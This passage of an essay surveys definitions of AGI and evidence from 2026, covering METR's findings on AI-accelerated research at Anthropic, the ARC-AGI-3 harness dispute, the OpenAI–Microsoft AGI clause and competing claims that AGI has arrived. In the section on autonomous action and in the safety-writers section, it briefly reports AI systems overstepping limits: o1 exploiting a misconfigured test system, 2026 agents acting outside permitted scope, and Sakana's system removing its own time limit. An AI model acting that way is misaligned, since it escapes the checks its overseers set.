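Legg and Hutter's definition gives most credit to an agent that can discover the rules of an unfamiliar environment. Video games test this better than exams do, provided the model was not trained on text about the game. Ajeya Cotra, an AI safety researcher now at METR, is interested in games for this reason. In August 2026, she checked her January forecasts on her blog, Planned Obsolescence.

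Claude Opus 4.7 finished *Pokémon Red* in May, after about 112,000 steps over months of play. Anthropic's later model Fable finished a related game, *Pokémon FireRed*, in about 50 hours in June. Cotra thought this was close to the time a typical ten-year-old would need. But both games are decades old and much has been written about them, so the models may have already memorized some of what they appeared to learn.

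Agents did worse on *Slay the Spire 2*, a newer card game with less to memorise. They won six of ten runs at the lowest difficulty and none of 21 runs two levels higher, even with software built specially for the game. Cotra judged this well below what a top player would achieve after 50 hours. She noted that the agents probably had less practice, but doubted that equal practice would have closed the gap.

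### Research and self-improvement

According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, the leading indicator most relevant to rapid gains in capability is how much AI speeds up AI research, which is where Good's intelligence explosion begins. By late 2026 there was evidence of such a speedup, though people were still directing the work.

According to OpenAI, its agents succeeded at 79% of requests to monitor a model's training and 72% of technical questions, but only 25% of requests to write code for the systems that run finished models. OpenAI's researchers said the key ideas behind GPT-6 Astra and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, still came mostly from people, although one reported that an agent had suggested important ideas. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, Zvi Mowshowitz quotes OpenAI's statement that GPT-6.2 Astra is its first released model to reach its "High"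 threshold for AI self-improvement.

Reports from a company's own staff can be misleading. In informal polls at Anthropic in October 2026, employees estimated on average that the newest internal model made them about 12 times as productive. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR considered the polls very weak evidence, because people answered with little effort and faster individuals don't make a company faster by the same factor. METR (2026) had criticised an earlier Anthropic staff survey in May for its small sample and how it framed the questions.

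METR then investigated Anthropic for 11 weeks, with access to results from unreleased models and interviews with about 15 employees. It found that scores on an index of benchmarks rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in the computing power used to train models did not explain the increase. It tentatively estimated that AI assistance accounted for about 80% of the increase.

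Outsiders can check little of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a statement that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces. He accepted that they made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the redacted details would help other developers go faster.

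Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that the speed-up ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when models from other companies are included. Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration.

A small experiment gives some independent support for the idea that better models speed up research. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which researchers randomly assigned people to work with either Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. Everyone had eight hours to make the same model-training program run faster. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the result that people with Opus 4.6 reached in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. The pilot compared two AI models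 on a single task, so it doesn't show how much faster people work with AI than without it.

Choosing what to study is a different skill from carrying out a study. In November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements with longer and more open-ended tasks. According to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), some abilities were still improving exponentially. But when METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Mathematics suited AI better, because a computer can check a formal proof. By August 2026, AI agents had found proofs or counterexamples for more than a dozen open questions, though Cotra's readers doubted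 that the agents could write up their results well enough for a leading journal.

### Acting without instructions, and acting physically

An examiner asks the questions and a judge keeps the conversation going, so neither test shows what a machine would do if left to pursue a goal. Alexander's essay describes an early case from 2024, when OpenAI tested its model o1 on hacking. The testers had set up the exercise wrongly, so o1 could not reach the file it was supposed to get. It found a badly configured part of the testers' system and used that to get the file. OpenAI called the behaviour benign but said it "reflects key elements of instrumental convergence and power seeking". Omohundro had predicted such behaviour of his chess robot, and this is a small example of it. In 2026, agents from leading AI companies acted outside their permitted scope in several incidents that were more serious.

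AI agents are less impressive at working independently when a project involves many people. Cotra had given AI a 20% chance of organising a typical wedding for 100 guests by the end of 2026, including negotiating with caterers and making a seating chart. In August she judged AI "very clearly far from" doing this, and expected unreliability and poor judgment to be serious obstacles. She did not know whether an agent had organised even a child's birthday party from start to finish.

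Physical skill is even further from what a conversation or written exam measures. METR's tasks are all done on a computer, so the growth in time horizons doesn't show whether a robot could make coffee in an unfamiliar kitchen. Metaculus's stricter question about general AI, which includes a model-car test, was still open in the second half of 2026. Forecasters nevertheless expect physical skill to follow. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* reports that since about 2020 the predicted wait for AGI has fallen from around 50 years to five, even under definitions that include robotics.

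The table compares the capabilities that the early arguments assumed. Each date is that of the evidence described above, though weaker signs of some abilities appeared earlier.

| Capability | Does a conversation or exam measure it? | When evidence appeared | Latest figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning new domains on the job | Slightly, if a judge has time to teach the machine something | 2026, in video games | *Slay the Spire 2*: 6 wins in 10 runs at the lowest difficulty, 0 in 21 two levels higher |
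| Long tasks | No; even a long exam consists of short pieces | 2023 to 2026, gradually | 50% horizon of at least 16 hours on software tasks; 46% success on real two- to four-hour tasks at OpenAI |
| Autonomous action | No; the judge or examiner directs each step | 2024, in a hacking test | No common scale; no known AI-planned wedding by August 2026 |
| Physical skill | No | Not in METR's measurements, which cover only computer work | No time horizon; Metaculus's model-car question still open in the second half of 2026 |
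| Research | Only the knowledge it requires | 2026, most clearly in mathematics | More than a dozen open mathematical questions settled; no useful AI-designed evaluation in METR's test |
| Self-improvement | No | 2025 to 2026, with people in charge | Benchmark scores at Anthropic rising 1.9 times as fast as before, probably mostly because of AI assistance |

### Separate abilities or a delay?

One can read this record as showing that exam skill and autonomous capability are separate. Language models learned to converse from enormous amounts of text, but there is no comparable record of the decisions people make over weeks of work. Companies improved their agents largely through reinforcement learning, in which a system attempts a task many times and training strengthens whatever succeeded. This works well for code and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer, but is hard to apply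 to tasks like choosing a research direction, where success may take years to confirm. On this reading, the other abilities did not come with conversation, so companies had to train for each of them, and some may be hard to train with current methods.

Alternatively, the gap may have been a delay of a few years within a single development. The agents of 2026 are still language models, with tools and more training. GPT-4 could already carry out tasks to a small degree in 2023, and METR estimates that horizons have doubled about every 131 days since then. Three years is short compared with the seven decades between Turing's paper and the first machines that could talk well. If METR's findings at Anthropic are correct, someone who took GPT-4.5's success in March 2025 as a sign that AI would soon speed up AI research would have been right within about 19 months.

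The two readings differ on whether progress on tasks that a computer can check will carry over to those it can't. The second reading would gain a lot of support if models trained mainly on code and mathematics also became good at designing evaluations and planning weddings, and the first would if each kind of work needed its own methods and data. The evidence already favours a delay for software, but it is still weak for judgment and physical work. On either reading, the second premise fails as a claim about what a fluent machine can already do, because GPT-4 and GPT-4.5 were fluent and could not do these things. Bostrom's "very short step" may still be right if a short step can include a few years and a great deal of extra training.

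Yudkowsky had imagined that his seed AI would start with skill at programming. Language models also differed in this respect, because they acquired broad knowledge first and only later became good enough at programming to help build their successors.

### What safety writers have said since

In a 2024 essay, Alexander asks why so few people were impressed as machines reached one milestone after another. He considers three explanations: intelligence is easier to mimic than people expected, people are too proud to credit a machine with it, or intelligence always looks like search and pattern-matching once people can see how it works. He accepts all three but leans towards the last.

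Alexander then makes the same argument about danger. He writes that around 2010 the obvious warning signs seemed to be an AI lying to achieve its goals, editing its own code to gain power or hacking its way out of a test. By 2024 AIs had done things that fitted each description, and they seemed boring. The Japanese company Sakana had built an "AI scientist" that removed a time limit from its own program. A programmer who looked into it explained that the system was built to fix errors and had treated running out of time as an error. Alexander worried that "nothing will ever seem scary after a real AI does it".

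The lack of alarm in 2024 was more reasonable than this suggests. Omohundro and Yudkowsky feared a machine that would seek power and be competent enough to get it, but Sakana's program could barely write a coherent paper. People did react when more capable agents misbehaved. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that after the hacking incidents of 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a voluntary worldwide slowdown. OpenAI and Google DeepMind supported him, but President Trump and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, did not.

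In her review, Cotra found that AI was well ahead of her forecasts in mathematics, a bit ahead in games, and roughly on track in logistics. Overall, it was reaching her milestones 30% to 50% faster than she had predicted. She did not conclude that more extreme events had become more likely by the same amount, partly because she had chosen tasks that were easy to specify, and AI does better on such tasks. But she saw nothing in 2026 to rule out an intelligence explosion that year.

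In November, after reading METR's report on Anthropic, Cotra thought the company had already crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its safety policy. METR was more cautious in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from the company's July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

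Not all safety researchers had expected this. Mowshowitz says in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement) that the result did not surprise him but surprised many others, including METR's own team. Ryan Greenblatt, another safety researcher, had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026.

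## Definitions by work, learning and contract, and the AGI claims of 2026

By the time language models could pass professional exams and short Turing tests, researchers and companies had also defined AGI by the work a system can do, how efficiently it learns, or its scores on a range of mental abilities. OpenAI and Microsoft wrote the term into a contract, where it affected who could use OpenAI's technology. Whether AGI had arrived, as people began to claim in 2026, depended a good deal on the definition used.

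### Economic work

OpenAI's Charter, a statement of principles published in April 2018, defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Like Nilsson's employment test, this definition is based on jobs, but it requires machines to do better than people. The Charter also promises that if a safety-conscious project with compatible values comes close to building AGI before OpenAI does, OpenAI will stop competing with it and start helping. A typical trigger would be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years". Estimating that chance requires first deciding what would count as success.

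"Most" is hard to apply because it could refer to jobs or to wages. Suppose an economy has 10 lawyers earning $300,000 each and 60 call-centre workers earning $30,000 each. A machine that could do only the call-centre work would cover 86% of the jobs but 37.5% of the wages. Ben Mann, a co-founder of Anthropic, has proposed a test that can be weighted by money. As Fletcher and Khan describe it, an AI passes his "Economic Turing Test" for a job if it does the work and the employer hires it without knowing that it is an AI. Mann would call AI transformative once it could pass for half of all jobs, weighted by money, so the call-centre machine would fall short.

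Rebecca Johnson, an AI evaluation specialist at the University of Sydney, objects to any definition of AGI based on economic value. She told Information Age that what counts as economically valuable depends on wages, regulation and what a society chooses to reward. Looking after an elderly parent, for example, counts if the family hires a carer but not if a daughter does it.

OpenAI has also used other wordings. *The OpenAI Mission* (Brockman and Sutskever, 2019) uses "automated systems" where the Charter has "highly autonomous systems". *Our vision for the future of AGI* defines AGI as "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans", which mentions neither work nor autonomy. Johnson asks which humans this means and what the systems must be smarter at. *Our principles* (Altman, April 2026) repeats that OpenAI's mission is to ensure that AGI benefits everyone, but doesn't define the term.

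In *How to Test for Artificial General Intelligence*, the computer scientist Andrew Ng (2026) proposed a "Turing-AGI Test" based on work. The test subject, either a machine or a skilled professional, gets a computer with internet access, a web browser and video-call software. A judge designs several days of work for the subject to do through that computer, such as training as a call-centre operator and then taking calls, with feedback along the way. The machine passes if it does the work as well as a skilled human.

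Ng kept Turing's rule that the judge can ask for anything. Developers tune their models, at least indirectly, to benchmarks with published questions, but they can't tune a model to a job the judge hasn't devised yet. He dropped the imitation because the Loebner contests had shown that faking typing errors helped programs fool judges. Unlike a bar exam, the test also measures learning on the job, because it includes a training period.

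Ng does not say how many jobs a machine must do or how many judges must test it. He considers it reasonable to define AGI as AI that can do any intellectual task a human can, but one successful week in a call centre would be weak evidence of that. The test also leaves out physical work. Ng wants the test partly to reduce hype, and he would be pleased if every machine failed it. He says companies make AGI seem close by setting a low bar, which misleads students choosing what to study and executives choosing what to invest in.

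Long-term work can expose weaknesses that short tasks do not. Huxiu's *GPT-6已经这么强，为什么我们还不肯叫它AGI？* (2026) describes a small shop in San Francisco that an AI ran by itself. The AI fell behind with the rent and approved staff leave indiscriminately, and the shop lost $62,000 in its first four months.

### How efficiently a system learns

François Chollet, the creator of the widely used programming library Keras, objected to defining intelligence by skill. In "On the Measure of Intelligence" (2019), he argued that enough training data can make a system skilled at a task, yet the system may still be unable to cope with anything new. He defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires skills, given what it already knows and how much practice it gets. For example, two people might get the same mark in a Finnish exam, one after 300 hours of lessons and the other after 3,000. The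 first would score much higher on Chollet's measure, unless she already spoke a related language such as Estonian.

Chollet also devised a set of puzzles, ARC, to test this. Each puzzle gives a few examples of a pattern, and the solver has to find the rule and apply it to a new case. Children can solve many of them. According to Huxiu, nobody beat the puzzles for five years despite a cash prize, and by the end of 2024 the best entry had solved just over half.

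The ARC Prize Foundation now runs the tests. It defines AGI as a system that can learn any skill people can, as efficiently as they do. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes the third version, which consists of unfamiliar turn-based games without instructions. The player has to explore, work out how the game behaves, guess the goal and plan a way to reach it. ARC Prize tested the games on about 500 members of the public, who between them solved every game. For each level, the human baseline is the median number of actions among the people who completed it. A player that needs fewer actions has learned the game from less experience.

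This measures only the experience a player gets inside the game, not the vast amount of text and practice used to train a language model beforehand. Joscha Bach objects to that amount of training when he says that an intelligent system shouldn't need to read the whole internet. ARC Prize tries to limit the advantage training gives by building the games from very basic concepts, so that knowing law or history doesn't help. But a company could still train its model on many similar games. Toby Walsh of the University of New South Wales told Information Age that the benchmark measures "fluid intelligence", the ability to adapt to new problems, and leaves out much of the rest of human intelligence.

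### Levels of breadth and performance

In 2023, Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed a grid of "Levels of AGI" instead of a single threshold. The grid has six levels of performance, from no AI to superhuman, and two categories of breadth, narrow and general. A general system handles a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. According to *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025), a "Competent" AGI performs at the 50th percentile of skilled adults on most tasks, an "Expert" at the 90th and a "Virtuoso" at the 99th, while a "Superhuman" one outperforms everyone. AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, is a narrow system at the Virtuoso level.

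With levels, a system can be rated as general but not yet good, which a single threshold doesn't allow. Readers of the framework disagree about where it places the language models of its time. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* places systems from around 2024 at "Emerging AGI", the level below Competent. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* says that Morris's group rated the systems of 2023 as competent narrow AI and not as any level of AGI. A chatbot that writes competent essays but does most other things badly could plausibly fit either rating.

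The rating also depends heavily on the list of tasks. A machine could perform at the 99th percentile on five tasks out of ten and at the 40th on the other five. It would not be rated Competent, because five is not most of ten. If the testers added one more task on which it performed at the 99th percentile, it would reach that level on six tasks out of 11 and be rated Virtuoso, skipping two levels without having changed. Fletcher and Khan point out more generally that the framework does not settle which tasks should count or how to sample them fairly.

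*Defining AI Agents* summarises a different criticism by Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, who thought the division of systems into narrow and general was too crude. They proposed five grades of generality, based on the number and variety of tasks a system has mastered.

In 2026 Google DeepMind published a successor, *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, which argues that existing tests don't cover the full breadth of human cognition and lack robust comparisons with people. Shane Legg, who had suggested the name AGI, co-wrote it. According to Huxiu, the paper divides cognition into ten faculties, including attention, learning and social cognition, and compares machines with ordinary people on each. DeepMind also offered $200,000 in prizes for new tests of the five faculties it considered hardest to measure with existing tests.

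### Ten abilities and one score

A group led by Dan Hendrycks had already used ten abilities in 2025 and combined them into a single number. Their paper, *A Definition of AGI*, requires an AGI to equal or surpass a well-educated adult in both the range of its mental abilities and its skill at them. Its more than 30 authors include Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI; the critic Gary Marcus; and Steve Omohundro, who worried in a 2008 paper about what a chess robot might do to avoid being switched off.

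The ten abilities come from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, which psychologists built from about a century of human test results. They gave people many tests and looked for groups of tests on which the same people tended to do well. Most major intelligence tests for individuals now follow this theory to some extent. Hendrycks and his colleagues therefore returned to Bringsjord and Schimanski's 2003 proposal to give machines the established tests of human mental ability.

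Each ability is worth 10 points, and a score of 100% means AGI. The points are divided among narrower skills. On-the-spot reasoning, for example, has 2 points for deduction, 4 for induction, 2 for understanding what other people know or believe, 1 for planning and 1 for adaptation. GPT-5 scored 7 out of 10 on it, losing 2 points on induction and 1 on adaptation. The table gives the results for all ten abilities.

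| Ability | Example of a task | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Name the Big Five personality traits | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Find the typing errors in a passage | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Solve problems from arithmetic to calculus | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Infer a hidden card-sorting rule from feedback | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Put a list of nonsense words in alphabetical order | 2 | 4 |
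| Storing long-term memories | Recall an address from earlier in the day | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | List many uses for a pencil; avoid inventing facts | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Find the path to the centre of a maze | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Say which of two notes is higher | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Copy as much of a passage as possible in a minute | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | | **27%** | **57%** |

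GPT-5's score of 57%, as a measure of progress towards AGI, does not help to predict when AGI will arrive. GPT-5 scored 30 points higher than GPT-4, but none of the gain came from memory storage, memory retrieval or speed. It could not remember last week's conversation any better than GPT-4 could, and a user who wanted an assistant to learn the job would notice this more than perfect marks in mathematics.

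The total also depends on the group's decision to add the ten scores with equal weights, which was meant to reward breadth. Multiplying them would have given both models a total of zero, because each scored zero for storing memories. Adding is reasonable if one ability can partly make up for the lack of another, but multiplying would be better if a mind can't be general without lasting memory.

The requirement of 100% is hard to reconcile with the idea of a well-educated adult. A deaf professor would lose most of the points for auditory processing, and a blind professor would lose most of those for visual processing, but nobody would deny that both have general intelligence. A score of 100% therefore can't be a necessary condition of general intelligence unless the definition makes allowances for such people.

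As with other human tests, someone would have to check that the scores mean the same thing for a machine. But a profile shows weaknesses that an exam average can hide, such as a zero in one area alongside an excellent score for general knowledge. Anyone can run the tasks by hand and replace the questions with new ones.

Hendrycks and his colleagues deliberately left out physical skills and economic value. They call their subject "human-level AI, not economy-level AI", and say that the score does not directly predict automation. A system could score 100%, matching a well-educated adult, and still not be AGI under OpenAI's Charter, because such an adult cannot outperform specialists at most kinds of work.

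### The clause between OpenAI and Microsoft

When Microsoft invested in OpenAI in July 2019, OpenAI announced that it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies", with Microsoft as its preferred partner for selling them. In *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) traces the wording of the AGI clause from that announcement until the clause disappeared.

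OpenAI stated the consequences more plainly on a web page that VentureBeat quoted in November 2023. The board of its nonprofit parent would decide when the company had "attained AGI" as the Charter defined it, and Microsoft's licences and other commercial terms would not cover such a system. The board's six members could thus have cut Microsoft off from OpenAI's best technology by deciding that it met the definition. Anthony Casey, a law professor at the University of Chicago, called the arrangement unusual but saw no legal obstacle to it.

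By then, the two companies had privately agreed on another test. In December 2024, the news site The Information described the 2023 agreement, citing documents that OpenAI had given investors. According to the passage Willison quotes, OpenAI would have achieved AGI only when it had systems with "the ability to generate the maximum total profits" to which its earliest investors were entitled. Those profits came to about $100 billion.

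A profit threshold has little to do with general intelligence, though it looks more precise than "most economically valuable work". A narrow system might meet it by designing very profitable drugs, and strong competitors might keep a brilliant general system from meeting it. The reported wording also refers to the ability to make the money, not to money already made, so the companies could still have disagreed about whether a system qualified. Fletcher and Khan ask how one would attribute the profit to the AI.

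The next change came with OpenAI's restructuring. In the joint announcement of 28 October 2025, OpenAI (2025) said that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI. It also reduced what depended on the declaration. Microsoft's rights to models and products would now last through 2032 and include models developed after AGI. Three things would still end once the panel had verified AGI:

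- Microsoft's exclusive rights to OpenAI's technology, and its position as the exclusive cloud provider for OpenAI's programming interface.
- OpenAI's payments to Microsoft of a share of its revenue.
- Microsoft's rights to confidential research methods, which would otherwise end in 2030.

Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* pointed out that it was unclear how the panel would work or which definition of AGI it would use. The Decoder found it ironic that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had called AGI "not a super useful term" two months before signing a deal that relied on it.

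On 27 February 2026, OpenAI (2026) and Microsoft said in a joint statement that the contractual definition of AGI and the process for determining it were unchanged. On 27 April, they changed the agreement. According to OpenAI (2026), Microsoft's licence would still last through 2032 but would no longer be exclusive. OpenAI's payments would continue through 2030, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", up to a total cap. The announcement doesn't mention AGI. Willison concluded from the phrase about technology progress that the AGI clause was dead, and The Verge reached the same conclusion. They are probably right, since fixed dates now governed the rights and payments that had depended on AGI, but the companies have not published the contract.

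The clause gave both companies a financial interest in the meaning of a scientific term, because OpenAI stood to gain from declaring AGI and Microsoft stood to lose. Fletcher and Khan argue that such a threshold can reward delay, vagueness about what systems can do and changes in the definition, even when the technology stays the same. They also mention a lawsuit that brought the definition before the courts, in which Elon Musk claimed that GPT-4 and two of its successors were already a form of AGI.

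After April 2026, OpenAI's executives could talk about AGI without the same contractual consequences. Huxiu reports that in September a journalist asked Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, whether he was formally declaring AGI. Brockman replied that the word was no longer tied to the agreement with Microsoft and was now more of a mission or spiritual concept. Huxiu does not infer that the companies dropped the clause to allow such remarks, and they could have had many other commercial reasons.

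### "AGI has arrived"

Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, said twice in 2026 that AGI existed. In 2023 he had defined it as software that could pass tests of normal human intelligence at a reasonably competitive level, and expected this within five years, according to Find Way's blog post *Jensen Huang’s definition of AGI* (2026). In March 2026 the podcaster Lex Fridman offered him another definition, an AI that could start, grow and run a technology company worth more than $1 billion. When Fridman asked whether that might happen within five to 20 years, Huang answered, "I think it's now."

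Huang had something less demanding in mind than Fridman had described. R&D World reports that he imagined an AI agent creating an app that went viral, was briefly worth a billion dollars and then faded away. He put the odds of 100,000 such agents building a company like Nvidia at zero. His version kept the billion-dollar valuation but dropped the requirement to run a company, which would have tested long-range planning. An app's brief popularity also depends a good deal on luck.

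OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that Brockman personally believed the company had reached AGI but left users to decide whether Astra met the definition. Asked whether Astra marked AGI's arrival, he said, "I think it might be about this model." He ended the briefing by saying, "Welcome to the AGI era." Earlier in the year he had said he was "70 to 80% there".

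Brockman's colleagues did not all agree with him. Huxiu notes that in the week before the launch, Altman said OpenAI was not quite at AGI but would have an internal system he would call AGI by the end of 2026. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, thought the company had come 80% of the way. Altman also called AGI an "irrelevant marketing term" in a podcast interview. OpenAI's official account announced the model with benchmark scores and did not mention AGI.

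On 6 September, Huang congratulated OpenAI on Astra and wrote on X that "AGI has arrived", this time without defining it. The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026) points out that OpenAI trained Astra on more than 100,000 Nvidia chips, and that Nvidia had invested $30 billion in OpenAI in February. Huang's commercial interest is a reason to want evidence from someone else, though it doesn't make his claim false. On the same day, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published an essay calling for extreme caution and predicting that voluntary slowdowns would become common.

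### ARC Prize's two scores

The most striking evidence for the claim came from ARC-AGI-3, a set of games that the leading models could hardly play earlier in 2026. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports scores of 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Opus 4.7. Astra scored 62.7% or 99.9%, depending on the harness (the software that connects a model to the game).

The dispute over harnesses had begun in July. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, had scored 7.8% in the official harness, which discarded its reasoning after every action. OpenAI objected in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) that this held the model back. One of the two settings let the model keep its reasoning between moves, and the other summarised older parts of a long session instead of cutting them off. According to The Decoder, ARC Prize replied that it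 left out such company-specific settings to compare models fairly.

When Astra appeared, ARC Prize tested it with and without OpenAI's two features. In the Standard harness, the model could carry forward only the notes it chose to write. The Provider Adapter harness added the two features. The table shows the scores at each setting for how much the model reasons before it acts.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
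|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The two headline scores come from different rows, so comparing them slightly overstates the effect of the harness at maximum effort and understates it at high effort. In the Provider Adapter harness, Astra did almost as well with no extra reasoning as with the most. This suggests that its main difficulty in the Standard harness was keeping track of what it had already worked out, and that heavy reasoning partly compensated for that difficulty.

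Which score is fairer depends on what is being compared. The Provider Adapter harness is closer to the conditions under which people played, because human players don't forget their thoughts between moves. The Standard harness treats every company's model alike, and its notes can be inspected, whereas nobody outside OpenAI can read the reasoning that the Provider Adapter harness preserves. ARC Prize now publishes both scores, and thinks that a future AGI should be able to solve the games under the standard conditions too.

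In the Provider Adapter harness, Astra at maximum effort used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient than machines even after machines could finish the games, and acknowledged that it was wrong about Astra. The model wrote down the rules of each game in a compact shorthand it invented. It was much less cost-efficient than people, however. The 99.9% run cost nearly $19,000, while ARC Prize had paid its human players about $13 per game attempted.

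OpenAI's launch page quoted Greg Kamradt of ARC Prize as saying that Astra was "effectively reaching human parity on the benchmark". ARC Prize called the result a major milestone but wrote, "we are not claiming that it is AGI". It says it had already stated, when it launched ARC-AGI-3, that a near-perfect score would not prove AGI. The benchmark's games have fixed rules and definite goals, which ordinary life often lacks. The foundation is now considering how to test open-ended innovation and AI's ability to improve itself.

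ARC Prize defines AGI by efficient learning and built a test of it, yet declined to call the machine that passed AGI. Critics could attack that decision, but the definition refers to *any* skill a human can acquire, and one family of abstract games is a small sample of those. The foundation had stated this limit beforehand, so it did not have to find a new objection after seeing the score.

### Older tests and Marcus's objections

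On 10 September the AGI Society, a research body associated with the AGI conferences, compared Astra with tests researchers had proposed over the years. Its *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) notes that neither Brockman nor Huang had named a definition, a test or a standard of evidence, and that no test of AGI is generally accepted. Its list includes Turing's game, the coffee test, the employment test, the Levels of AGI and the Lovelace Test, which a machine passes by producing something its designers cannot explain from how they built it.

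For both Turing's game and the Lovelace Test, the Society cites results from earlier GPT models rather than from Astra. Astra probably converses at least as well as GPT-4.5, but training can change how a model behaves, so a new experiment would be better. The Society itself warns against combining the achievements of several systems. OpenAI had just announced a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question about the equations of fluid flow, but a more capable internal model had produced the proof, and Astra had only helped to formalise and check it. Many of the other abilities on the Society's list had not been tested directly on Astra.

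Astra's quoted scores on practical benchmarks included 72.6% for operating a computer and 41.4% on AutomationBench, compared with 97.6% on the hardest tier of a research-level mathematics test. A definition that emphasises difficult reasoning would therefore favour Astra much more than one that requires reliable work. Goertzel, who helped popularise the term AGI, told Musser that Astra did nothing he couldn't do himself, though it was faster, and that it lacked a creative spark. His first complaint sets a higher standard than most definitions, which require a machine only to match people.

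Marcus answered Huang within hours. Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* quotes his objection that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions" and was attempting "a takeover of a scientific question by corporate fiat". Marcus was right that Huang had given no definition. In a talk in October 2025, Marcus had repeated his view that language models fail in situations unlike those in their training data. Astra's results in unfamiliar games are evidence against the strongest form of this view, although the games are simple compared with the situations Marcus has in mind.

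Forrester, a market research company, accused Marcus of moving the goalposts. Marcus had helped to write the ten-ability definition, but in September he instead cited ten tasks from his bet with Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher. The two had agreed that completing at least eight tasks would be strong evidence of generality. Forrester thinks several of the tasks describe superintelligence rather than AGI.

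The charge is partly fair. The definition that Marcus co-signed requires the abilities of one well-educated adult, and a machine that met it in full could still fail the test in his bet. But he and Brundage made the bet at the end of 2024, before the ten-ability definition and long before Astra, so he did not invent a harder test in response to the model's success. He has endorsed two standards of different difficulty, and would need to say which one he means by AGI.

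## Whether the definitions became stricter or looser

Marcus's complaint about Huang and Forrester's complaint about Marcus are both common. Some people think companies lower the standard so that they can announce success, while others think sceptics raise it whenever a machine meets it. It may also be that few people have changed their standards, and that an old disagreement has become harder to ignore.

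### Four accounts of the dispute

The AI effect is the tendency to stop calling a task a sign of intelligence once a machine can do it. Krašovec (2025), in *The AI effect today*, quotes the historian Pamela McCorduck, who wrote that whenever somebody got a computer to do something like play good checkers, "there was a chorus of critics to say, but that's not thinking". Wikipedia's *AI effect* traces the idea to 1970, when the computer scientist Bertram Raphael described AI as a label for problems that people can't yet get a computer to solve properly. Raphael was describing a research field, though, and researchers can stop working on a solved problem without deciding that the solution wasn't intelligent.

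Krašovec offers a psychological explanation. People experience their own intelligence as self-awareness, so calling a machine intelligent seems to imply that it is aware. Because they are sure it isn't, they avoid the conflict by denying that it is intelligent. Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence* also describes rising standards. It suggests that most people in 1995 would have called today's systems humanlike, and notes that GPT-4.5's success in the Turing test barely made the news.

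In *The Five Stages of AGI Grief*, Marcus argues that the standard has gone down. He objects to definitions based on economic work or profit, to people who claim AGI has been achieved by fitting the definition to existing systems, and to essays about AGI that never define it. He says his own standard has not changed since May 2023, when he defined AGI as any "flexible and general" intelligence whose resourcefulness and reliability are at least "comparable" to a person's. According to Marcus, Goertzel and Legg both approved this wording at the time.

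In 2026 the researcher Irving compared AGI to the Bay Area as a driver's destination. Someone leaving New York doesn't need to know whether "the Bay Area" means San Francisco, Oakland or San Jose, because the route is the same for days. Near the end, passengers who meant different cities will start to argue, although none of them has changed their mind. The same applies to forecasts if machines meet one definition of AGI in 2026 and another in 2036. A forecaster in 1966 would have put them 60 and 70 years away, which sound much the same, but a forecaster in 2026 would answer "now" for one and "in ten years" for the other.

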